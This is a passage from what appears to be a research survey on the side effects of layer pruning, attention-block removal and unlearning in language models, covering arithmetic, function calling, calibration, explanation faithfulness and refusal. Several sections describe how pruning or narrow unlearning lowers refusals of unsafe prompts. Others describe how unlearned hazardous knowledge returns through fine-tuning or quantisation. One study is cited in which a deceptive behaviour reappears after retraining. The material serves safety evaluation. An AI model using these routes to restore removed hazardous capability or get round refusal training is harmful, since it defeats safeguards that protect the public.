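Removing one layer can severely damage a model's performance on some tasks and hardly affect it on others. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed each layer in turn from three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing others caused sharp drops in mathematics and coding. The positions of these critical layers varied between models. News summarisation held up much better, except where removing a layer damaged the model's text in general.

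The pruned models often still wrote fluently when their mathematics or coding collapsed. One reasoned correctly about a farmer's chickens until it multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. To test arithmetic separately from long reasoning, the researchers asked 200 short questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell here too, so the models had lost more than the ability to write out a long solution. In code, removing layer 23 from the Qwen model led to many more unmatched parentheses.

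Long reasoning can also fail for other reasons. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even very few layers could eliminate the benefit a model gets from reasoning longer, while leaving its scores on knowledge tests largely unchanged. The pruned models got stuck in loops and checked their own work less. A model can both calculate badly and fail to notice its mistakes, so the two explanations are compatible.

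Dhoka and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities in four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed the layers that changed the direction of the stream least, assuming these layers matter least. The table shows how much of each ability the models retained, with chance-corrected figures in brackets where guessing earns points. Structured output means writing data in a required format, and safety is the average of how often a model refuses unsafe prompts and how often it answers harmless ones.

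| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | OLMo 2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Safety | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.80 (0.37) | 0.77 (0.29) | 0.85 (0.64) |
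| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.76 (−0.05) | 0.57 (0.24) | 0.87 (0.68) | 0.72 (0.09) |

Every model lost almost all of its ability to call functions and do mathematics. In Llama and Qwen, most function-calling failures were due to malformed output. Only 6% of Llama's responses contained a call that a program could read, and none of Qwen's did. These models may still have been able to choose the right tool, but an application that depends on the call would stop working either way.

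The researchers chose how many layers to remove from each model so that the damage would be large but still measurable, so the table cannot show which model is most robust. It probably does show the kind of damage to expect, since a lighter cut had a similar pattern. Removing four of Qwen's 28 layers was enough to eliminate its function calling and nearly all its mathematics. Llama was less affected by the loss of one layer, keeping at least 0.75 of every ability except mathematics, which fell to 0.35. Removing a second layer reduced its function calling to zero, so testing the removal of one layer tells a developer little about the removal of two.

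### Scores that guessing props up

Without the figures in brackets, knowledge and safety would look like the most robust abilities in the table. Raw retention overstates a damaged model's remaining ability most when the original score was already close to chance, as Llama's was on MMLU.

Subtracting chance removes this bias, but it makes small samples more of a problem. Dhoka and colleagues used 300 MMLU questions, of which guessing would get 75 right. The unpruned Llama got only about 22 more than that, so each additional question the pruned model gets right raises its corrected retention by almost 0.05. The figure of −0.05 means the pruned model got about one fewer right than guessing would. This is good evidence that the pruned model was answering at chance, but a test on which the original model barely beats chance is a poor measure of how much knowledge a removal destroys.

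The correction also weakens the study's finding that the six abilities broke in a very similar order in all four models. Agreement between the models, measured by Kendall's *W* on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 with raw retention but 0.62 with corrected retention. Function calling and mathematics were still among the worst affected in every model, but the order of the other abilities depended on the model.

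### What short retraining restores

Developers usually retrain a model after removing layers. Dhoka and colleagues trained the pruned model on the original model's answers to general instructions and to prompts for each damaged skill. They divided the training equally among six kinds of data, first with one million tokens in total and then with 4.48 million. The table shows retention.

| | Function calling, 1 million | Function calling, 4.48 million | Mathematics, 1 million | Mathematics, 4.48 million |
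| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Function calling recovered quickly, perhaps because the models had mainly lost the required format. Mathematics recovered slowly and remained far below its original level. Longer training improved mathematics in every model but made SmolLM2 worse at function calling. The training data resembled the tests (the mathematics prompts, for example, came from the training portion of GSM8K), so recovery on unfamiliar problems may be weaker.

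Training the pruned Llama on a million tokens of instructions raised its MMLU score from chance to 1.15 times its original level. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it had probably kept much of its knowledge after pruning but could not pick the right letter. A fall to chance on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that removing part of a model has erased knowledge, especially if somebody could retrain the model later.

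Larger models also recover only part of their mathematical ability. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, average accuracy on their short arithmetic questions fell from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining brought it back to 51.1%. To make recovery easier, they then trained all the weights of the pruned models on GSM8K problems alone. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5% on GSM8K, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

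Far more training may not solve this either. The researchers tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens, and found that it still had trouble with simple arithmetic. However, Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers, and its makers have reported better results after further training that the public version did not receive.

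### Refusal after pruning and retraining

Removing layers made all four small models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. They refused between 66% and 97% of them before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers the models did give were harmful, and models this badly damaged may not have been able to give much useful help.

They checked their phrase-matching program against human labels for 240 responses, and the two agreed 92% of the time. They also found that the program had been missing refusals from Llama because the model wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, so they fixed this and rescored all the responses.

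Retraining changed refusals of unsafe and harmless prompts together. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When the retraining data included the original model's answers to safety prompts, the pruned model also learned its excessive caution, refusing 59% of harmless prompts after one million tokens. A planning program that allocated training data based on short trial runs assigned no safety data to Qwen, and the resulting model refused only 6% of harmless prompts but just 50% of unsafe ones.

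The safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts it answers. The unpruned Qwen model scores 0.73, refusing 97% of unsafe prompts and answering 49% of harmless ones. The retrained model scores almost the same, 0.72, but it refuses only 50% of unsafe prompts and answers 94% of harmless ones. A report that gave only the average would hide this drop in refusals of unsafe prompts.

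The trade-off between the two refusal rates depends on the training mixture. With another mixture, which had more data for the abilities that pruning had damaged most, Qwen refused 9% of harmless prompts and, judging by its average score, about two-thirds of unsafe ones. Refusals of unsafe prompts still fell a lot, but the trade-off was much better than with the planned mixture.

### Calibration after removing attention layers

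A less drastic method removes only a layer's attention block and keeps its feed-forward block. In earlier research, removing eight attention blocks from Mistral 7B lowered its average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight feed-forward blocks lowered it to 0.534. Tropeano and colleagues asked whether other properties hold up as well as accuracy does. They removed up to 16 attention blocks, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion weights each, and tested each version on eight datasets.

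Calibration got worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows how differently accuracy and ECE can change. BoolQ involves answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, RTE deciding whether one statement follows from another, SST-2 deciding whether a film review is positive, and ARC Easy answering school science questions.

| Model and test | Attention blocks removed | Accuracy | ECE |
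| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, RTE | 4 | 0.697 → 0.700 | 0.045 → 0.092 |
| Llama 3 8B, BoolQ | 16 | 0.821 → 0.807 | 0.060 → 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B, BoolQ | 11 | 0.777 → 0.759 | 0.029 → 0.087 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC Easy | 16 | 0.815 → 0.564 | 0.076 → 0.232 |
| Qwen3 4B, SST-2 | 12 | 0.899 → 0.900 | 0.088 → 0.039 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 13 | 0.836 → 0.731 | 0.074 → 0.022 |

In the first three rows, accuracy hardly changes while the calibration error doubles or triples. Qwen's calibration improves at the same accuracy. Mistral's calibration also improves, even though its accuracy falls by ten percentage points, because its confidence falls too. A low ECE after a removal therefore doesn't show that the removal was harmless.

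The BoolQ results are stronger evidence than the RTE result because BoolQ has 3,270 questions and RTE has only 277. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers were spread evenly over the five confidence groups that a two-way choice allows, its ECE would be about 0.04 on RTE and about 0.01 on BoolQ by chance. The researchers report significance tests for accuracy but not for ECE, so the smaller ECE changes on the smaller datasets may be noise.

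ECE also doesn't show whether a model has become too confident or not confident enough. The researchers found that average confidence tended to fall as they removed more attention blocks. A model with too little confidence might hand over too many cases to a human, while one with too much might let wrong answers through. A tester can tell the two apart by reporting average confidence next to accuracy.

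Removing one more attention block can abruptly change a model's calibration. On TweetEval, which asks about the sentiment of tweets, Llama 3 had an accuracy of 0.624 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.082 with eight blocks removed. With nine removed, accuracy was 0.387 and ECE was 0.304. These jumps were common on datasets where the answer is a single short word, perhaps because the model's confidence then depends on very few tokens. Results from a model with more or fewer blocks removed are therefore a poor substitute for testing the version that users will get.

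### Explanations that stop matching the model

Tropeano and colleagues also tested explanations, by which they mean rankings of the input words that mattered most to an answer. Two standard programs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, produce such rankings by changing the input and watching the model's confidence. An explanation is faithful if the words it ranks highly really did drive the answer. One measure of this, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in confidence when the tester deletes the top-ranked words:

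$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k)\right]$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's confidence in its answer to the full input $x$, and $r_k$ is a set of top-ranked words, ranging from the top 10% to the top 50%. A high value means the model's confidence depended on those words.

On BoolQ, removing a single attention block from Llama 3 lowered the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations, a measure of their faithfulness, from 0.384 to 0.088. The change could not be detected from accuracy, which went from 0.821 to 0.820, or from expected calibration error, which went from 0.060 to 0.059. Removing two more blocks brought comprehensiveness back to 0.369. Kernel SHAP showed the same fall and recovery. These figures come from 200 questions and are among the most extreme in the study, but faithfulness got worse in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and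 explanation method.

Part of this decline may just reflect lower confidence, since a model that starts out less confident has less room for its confidence to fall when words are removed. The ranked words still matched the words that human annotators considered relevant about as well as before, though each annotator marked only eight examples per dataset. An explanation could therefore look just as sensible after a removal but describe the model's behaviour less accurately, which could mislead people who rely on it.

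### Applying these results to partial skipping

The studies of full removal don't show that DeLask has the same side effects. DeLask halves a layer's contribution instead of deleting it, acts only on tokens where it detects a reversal, and leaves the first half of the network and the final layer unchanged. Both the near-total loss of function calling and the changes in refusal that came with retraining occurred in very small models with layers permanently removed. DeLask doesn't require retraining, and developers can switch it off.

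DeLask leaves every layer in place but can still damage the same abilities. When DeLask started at layer 4, mathematics again suffered most, with Llama 3 keeping 0.68 of its GSM8K score. On the multiple-choice tests, it kept 0.87 of its chance-corrected score on MMLU and 0.77 on ARC Challenge.

One likely reason is that errors accumulate over a long answer. A multiple-choice test needs only one decision, but DeLask runs its test at every token the model writes. Suppose it wrongly weakens a useful layer on 1% of tokens, independently of one another. The chance of at least one such mistake in an answer of 200 tokens is

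$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Most of these mistakes would probably do no harm, because the most likely token would stay the same. But one wrong digit can ruin a calculation, and one missing bracket can invalidate a function call. Li and colleagues don't report how often DeLask acts, and none of their tests requires the model to call a function or write code. Function calling and coding would be sensible abilities to test first, along with refusal and calibration, because full removal disturbed all of them and DeLask's effect on them is unknown.

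## Evidence from unlearning

A developer who prunes weights or skips layers chooses what to take out of the network. In unlearning, the developer chooses examples instead, and the training procedure determines which weights change. It usually minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The objective doesn't cover text outside the forget and retain sets. If the forget set is papers on dangerous viruses and the retain set is general encyclopedia text, the model's knowledge of vaccines survives only to the extent that it depends on weights the model also uses for the encyclopedia text. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) gives a milder example, in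 which a model that unlearned the Harry Potter books also refuses harmless questions about *Fantastic Beasts*.

Unlearning, as the term is used here, does not mean deletion. Yoon, Jun and No argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers should reserve the term for methods that make a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Much of the evidence on side effects comes from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so a lower score does not show that the knowledge is gone.

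### Two ways of pushing a model away

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing each weight in the direction that makes the forget set less likely. A model needs grammar and common vocabulary to predict a sentence about a virus, so the weights behind those abilities change too. The loss can also rise without limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) warns that updates that overshoot can erase neighbouring abilities and often leave a model writing gibberish.

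Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds a brake. Let $r$ be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original. Differentiating the NPO loss shows that its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

where β is a positive constant. At the start $r$ is 1, so the factor is also 1. If β is 1, the factor has dropped to 0.02 by the time the answer is 100 times less likely than before, and the push nearly stops. The brake limits how far the model moves, but the push still acts on every weight that made the text likely.

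Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the residual stream instead of the output. The developer picks a layer, a fixed random direction $u$ and a length $c$, then trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \alpha_f\,\lVert h_f - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\lVert h_r - h_r^{\text{original}}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_f$ and $h_r$ are the stream vectors at that layer for tokens in the forget and retain sets. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing all the forget-set vectors to a single point. Later layers then receive much the same input whatever the text was about, so the model cannot answer. The loss depends only on the layers up to the chosen one, so training leaves the later layers, and any knowledge they hold, unchanged.

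RMU relies on the early layers to tell forget-set text from other text, so its effects can spread to harmless text that resembles the forget set. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single forget-set token in an otherwise harmless question could make unlearned models misbehave. They compare such tokens to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular input appears. Adding a little random noise to the retain-set vectors during training made the models less sensitive to these tokens.

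### Damage at a distance from the forget set

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. They compared perplexity before and after unlearning on the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on other topics.

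On average, damage fell with distance in all six combinations of model and method, but it did not reach zero. For Llama with gradient ascent, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

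Perplexity on unrelated topics more than doubled, while accuracy on them fell by about three points. The three kinds of text rank in the same order on both measures, but the damage looks much worse when measured by perplexity.

NPO and UNDIAL looked much gentler, multiplying perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65. But a method that barely forgets will also do little damage. Su and colleagues therefore divide the damage to any other text by the damage to the forget set:

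$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on other text})}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on forget set})}$$

A value of 0 means the other text was unharmed, and 1 means it was harmed as much as the target. For gradient ascent, the averages in the table give about 0.78 for text on the same topic and 0.52 for text on other topics, so unrelated text was damaged roughly half as much as the text the researchers meant to remove.

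They then tried to predict ρ before unlearning, using 80 features of the texts. The most informative feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (vectors that summarise what a text is about). Unlearning did more damage to passage sets that were closer to the forget set. Forget sets with longer or more similar passages also tended to cause more damage. Features that compared the two sets were more informative than features of either set alone.

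When the researchers left out each topic in turn, the best of three regression models explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in ρ. On a tenth topic that they had kept aside throughout, it explained between 58% and 89%. NPO was generally the hardest method to predict.

The predictor's ability to rank risks is less certain. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL and at least 0.51 for NPO. But in a control experiment on Llama, described as using the same protocol, the full predictor scored only 0.54 to 0.59 for all three methods, which is hard to reconcile with the UNDIAL figures. The distance between the averages alone scored 0.35 to 0.60 in that control, so a developer could get much of the benefit from one simple calculation.

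Building the full predictor takes many unlearning runs, because it is trained on the measured damage from 90 forget sets. It would suit a company that handles frequent removal requests better than one planning a single fix. The researchers did not test RMU, whose damage may spread differently. Still, their results suggest that retain data would help most if it were close to the forget set. General text such as WikiText, a common retain set, misses much of this nearby material.

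### Similar forgetting with different damage

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models of 3 to 32 billion weights. The benchmarks were WMDP, TOFU (facts about invented authors) and MUSE (memorised news and books), though the largest model was run on only part of this set. The paper examined each method's effects on the forget text, on "adjacent" text from the same field that the model should keep, and on generic text.

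TRIAGE measures change inside the model. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts $C$, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions on those texts are to that weight. If $F(C)$ is the list of these sensitivities, the shift is

$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F_{\text{before}}(C) - F_{\text{after}}(C)\rVert}{\lVert F_{\text{before}}(C)\rVert}$$

An update is a no-op if the shift is below 1.5% on forget, adjacent and generic text. It is globally destructive if the shift on generic text is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts. Any other update is partially localised if the shift is larger on forget text than on adjacent text, and collateral dominant if not.

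The table shows six of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with WMDP as the target. All figures are percentages, and accuracy lost is relative to the original score. The adjacent questions come from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security subjects.

| Method | Class | Shift, forget | Shift, adjacent | Shift, generic | Accuracy lost, WMDP | Accuracy lost, adjacent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
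| RSV | No-op | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| RMU | Partially localised | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

RMU, Adaptive RMU (which scales its target to the length of each text's own vectors) and gradient ascent each cut the model's WMDP score by about half. But Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy on adjacent subjects by almost twice as much as RMU did, and gradient ascent also multiplied perplexity on generic text by about a thousand. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score would miss these differences and rate the three methods about equal.

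Ordinary test questions also reveal those differences, so it is less clear what the internal measure adds. RMU and Adaptive RMU fall into different classes because the gap between two shifts is 1.01 for RMU and 0.19 for Adaptive RMU, but the margins of error on the adjacent shifts exceed one point. Across the 12 methods, the internal gap between forget and adjacent text had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). DPO produced a large internal shift on adjacent text but lost little accuracy there. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that DPO may have caused damage that the questions didn't detect, or an internal change without immediate consequences.

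The same method can also fall into different classes in different runs. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3 32B, partially localised on the two Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr 7B. A developer therefore can't infer the side effects of unlearning from published results on another model.

### Refusal lost in other domains

Some developers want a model to refuse less in one field, for example so that it can help security professionals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to reduce refusals in one domain and measured refusals in seven. The table shows the results when the target domain was "safety", their category for generally dangerous requests. The first seven rows give the percentage of prompts refused, and the last row gives MMLU accuracy.

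| | Mistral 7B, before | After | After, with retain data | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | After, with retain data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
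| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

In Mistral, refusals fell by 57 points in the target domain, cybersecurity and bias. When cybersecurity was the target, the effect spread less. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% for cybersecurity requests and from 94% to 64% for generally dangerous requests. Qwen's fell from 93% to 10% for cybersecurity requests and from 98% to 91% for generally dangerous ones.

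MMLU scores showed almost no sign of these side effects. They could hardly have shown more, because the researchers kept only versions of the model that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects.

Adding retain data from the affected domains repaired part of the damage. Mistral regained all the refusals it had lost on cybersecurity but only 30% of those on bias, and Qwen regained none of those on privacy. Including a domain in the retain set therefore gives it some protection but does not guarantee that the lost refusals will return.

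Mushtaq and colleagues suggest overlapping directions as an explanation. At the fifth layer of Mistral, the direction for "safety" was similar to the vectors for prompts in every other domain, while the direction for cybersecurity was similar mainly to the vectors for "safety" prompts. The pattern of refusals across domains matches these similarities, but with only two target domains, the match could be a coincidence.

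### Side effects from the direction RMU pushes towards

RMU's random direction looks like an arbitrary detail. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested what happens if the direction stands for something. In their variant, training adds a chosen direction to the forget-set vectors instead of replacing the vectors altogether. When they chose a direction linked to refusal, Llama 3 8B learned to refuse in general:

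| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 58.7 | 63.8 | 3.8% |
| Unlearned, random direction | 34.0 | 62.7 | 4.8% |
| Unlearned, refusal direction | 31.8 | 62.5 | 100.0% |

The two unlearned models have nearly the same scores on WMDP and MMLU, the two benchmarks researchers most often report for this kind of unlearning, but one of them put a refusal phrase in its answer to every harmless request.

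Other behaviours shifted in the same way. Training with a direction linked to truthfulness raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer from 39.0% to 44.9% in Zephyr 7B and from 28.2% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B. Removing that direction from the forget-set vectors instead lowered the scores to 26.1% and 24.1%. Random directions changed the scores by less than a percentage point.

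The researchers prove that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any given concept, so RMU is unlikely to shift one particular behaviour by accident. But after one run with a random direction, Mistral 7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews, which it had never done before. Another version unlearned with a random direction failed in this way on only 0.5% of negative reviews. Both versions scored about 25% on WMDP, the target benchmark, so an auditor could not tell from that score that one of them had stopped doing the review task.

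### Moving hazardous knowledge before removing it

Orgad and colleagues could not prune factual knowledge without damaging other abilities. One response is to rearrange the model first so that it has a separate part to remove. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, using three models with 128 or 256 experts per layer. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, and the model has to handle general text without them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

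The table compares REX with RMU used alone. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 25 on both tests.

| Model and topic | WMDP, original | WMDP, REX | WMDP, RMU | MMLU, original | MMLU, REX | MMLU, RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 44.1 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 37.4 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
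| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 85.0 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 | 26.8 | 74.3 | 71.9 | 72.6 |

Planning for removal did not make it cleaner, at least when measured immediately afterward. REX and RMU each had the lower WMDP score in three of the six cases, and RMU had the higher MMLU score in all six. According to the abstract, deleting the experts changes Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than three points, but that is relative to the modified model with its new experts still attached, whose score had already dropped to 80.1. The loss relative to the original model is 5.2 points.

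Most of the hazardous knowledge also remained after the new experts were deleted. For Qwen3.5 on biology, moving the knowledge into the new experts and deleting them lowered the WMDP score from 83.2 to 62.9, and the RMU cleanup then lowered it to 32.4. MMLU fell from 82.4 to 78.6 in the first step and to 77.2 in the second, so the cleanup removed more hazardous knowledge than the first step did and reduced MMLU less.

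A comparison with random deletion shows that some knowledge had moved into the new experts. Before the cleanup, Intern-S2 scored 79.4 on WMDP biology. Deleting the new experts lowered this to 64.3, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9. MMLU scores were about the same after both deletions.

After REX removed biology, the MMLU losses were concentrated in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. On these subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after a round of RMU alone. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU alone suppresses answers to the WMDP questions but leaves the surrounding knowledge in place.

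A model can use that surrounding knowledge to rebuild what it has unlearned. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They found that, because of such related facts, unlearning is much less effective than it appears when tested with direct questions. Thorough removal may therefore require some loss in neighbouring subjects. A medical school would still consider that loss damage, so a developer should decide before the unlearning run which neighbouring knowledge to include in the target.

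MMLU scores can also fail to reflect losses unrelated to the target. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5 by gradient ascent with a retain term left MMLU at 78.6 but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of math problems, from 85.8 to 0. In removing the same knowledge from Gemma 4, REX itself lowered the GSM8K score from 71.4 to 53.6, while RMU lowered it only to 65.4. Almost every unlearning method in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) left MMLU within two points of its original value, but the GSM8K results make this weak evidence that general ability survived.

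Planning for removal may work better if it starts before training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module from the start of training. Texts on a subject always update its module and only sometimes update the rest of the model. Deleting the module should then leave roughly the model that training without those texts would have produced.

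Each model's ability was measured by how much ordinary training would be needed to reach the same loss. On a collection of children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On general stories, the figures were 0.94 and 0.96. Tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language gave similar results. The evidence covers models of up to 5 billion weights, and the method does not help someone who already has a trained model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same principle to unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge, by adding removable parts to models of up to 32 billion weights.

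### The return of unlearned material

The main evidence for REX is how the models perform after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. The table shows WMDP biology scores.

| | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, fine-tuned with new experts attached | REX, fine-tuned without them |
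| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 |

After RMU, ordinary fine-tuning restored most of the lost score in all three models. The fine-tuning data contained little or no biology, so the models had probably kept the knowledge. REX held up better, but its main results assume that the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached and then deletes them. People who download the public model don't have those experts. The last column shows their case, in which REX loses between about half and two thirds of what it had gained.

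Training on the forgotten material is a harsher test. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO rose from 26% (chance level) to 51% on WMDP biology after three passes of this training. Ataee and Triantafillou found that models unlearned with RMU and Adaptive RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, while those wrecked by gradient ascent regained about one point at most. Low recovery can therefore mean that a model is too broken to relearn, so a tester has to check its general ability before counting low recovery as a success.

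The amount of retraining also affects whether a test detects that unlearning has failed. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that a deceptive behaviour appeared in only 2% to 3% of test cases after retraining on ten examples, but in 88% after twenty-five, so a tester who stopped at ten would have wrongly concluded that the fix was durable. The choice of data can mislead testers in the same way. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models seemed robust when retrained only on retain data, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the retraining also included forget data.

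*RepSelect* (2026) introduces a method that passed a test of this kind. Fine-tuning on 282 harmless documents raised the probability of forgotten answers by at most 0.1 points. But that is far less training than the 250 million tokens that undid RMU, so the result does not show that the unlearning would last through a full round of ordinary fine-tuning.

Knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Unlearning may change a weight so little that rounding cancels the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.44 and the storage format allows steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.4. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantisation as one of the easiest ways to recover unlearned information, because it needs no special prompts or further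 optimisation.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that results at 8 bits were generally close to those at full precision, while 4-bit quantisation did the most harm. Gradient ascent seemed to survive even 4 bits, but only because the model had lost nearly all its usefulness. *KUDA* (2026) found that hazardous knowledge removed with its method did not come back at either 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. Quantisation can also turn a tolerable side effect into a severe one. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, without a retain term, lost most of their usefulness once quantised. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model therefore has to run the hazard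 tests and the side-effect tests on the 4-bit version.

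## Backdoor removal, where the fault is known

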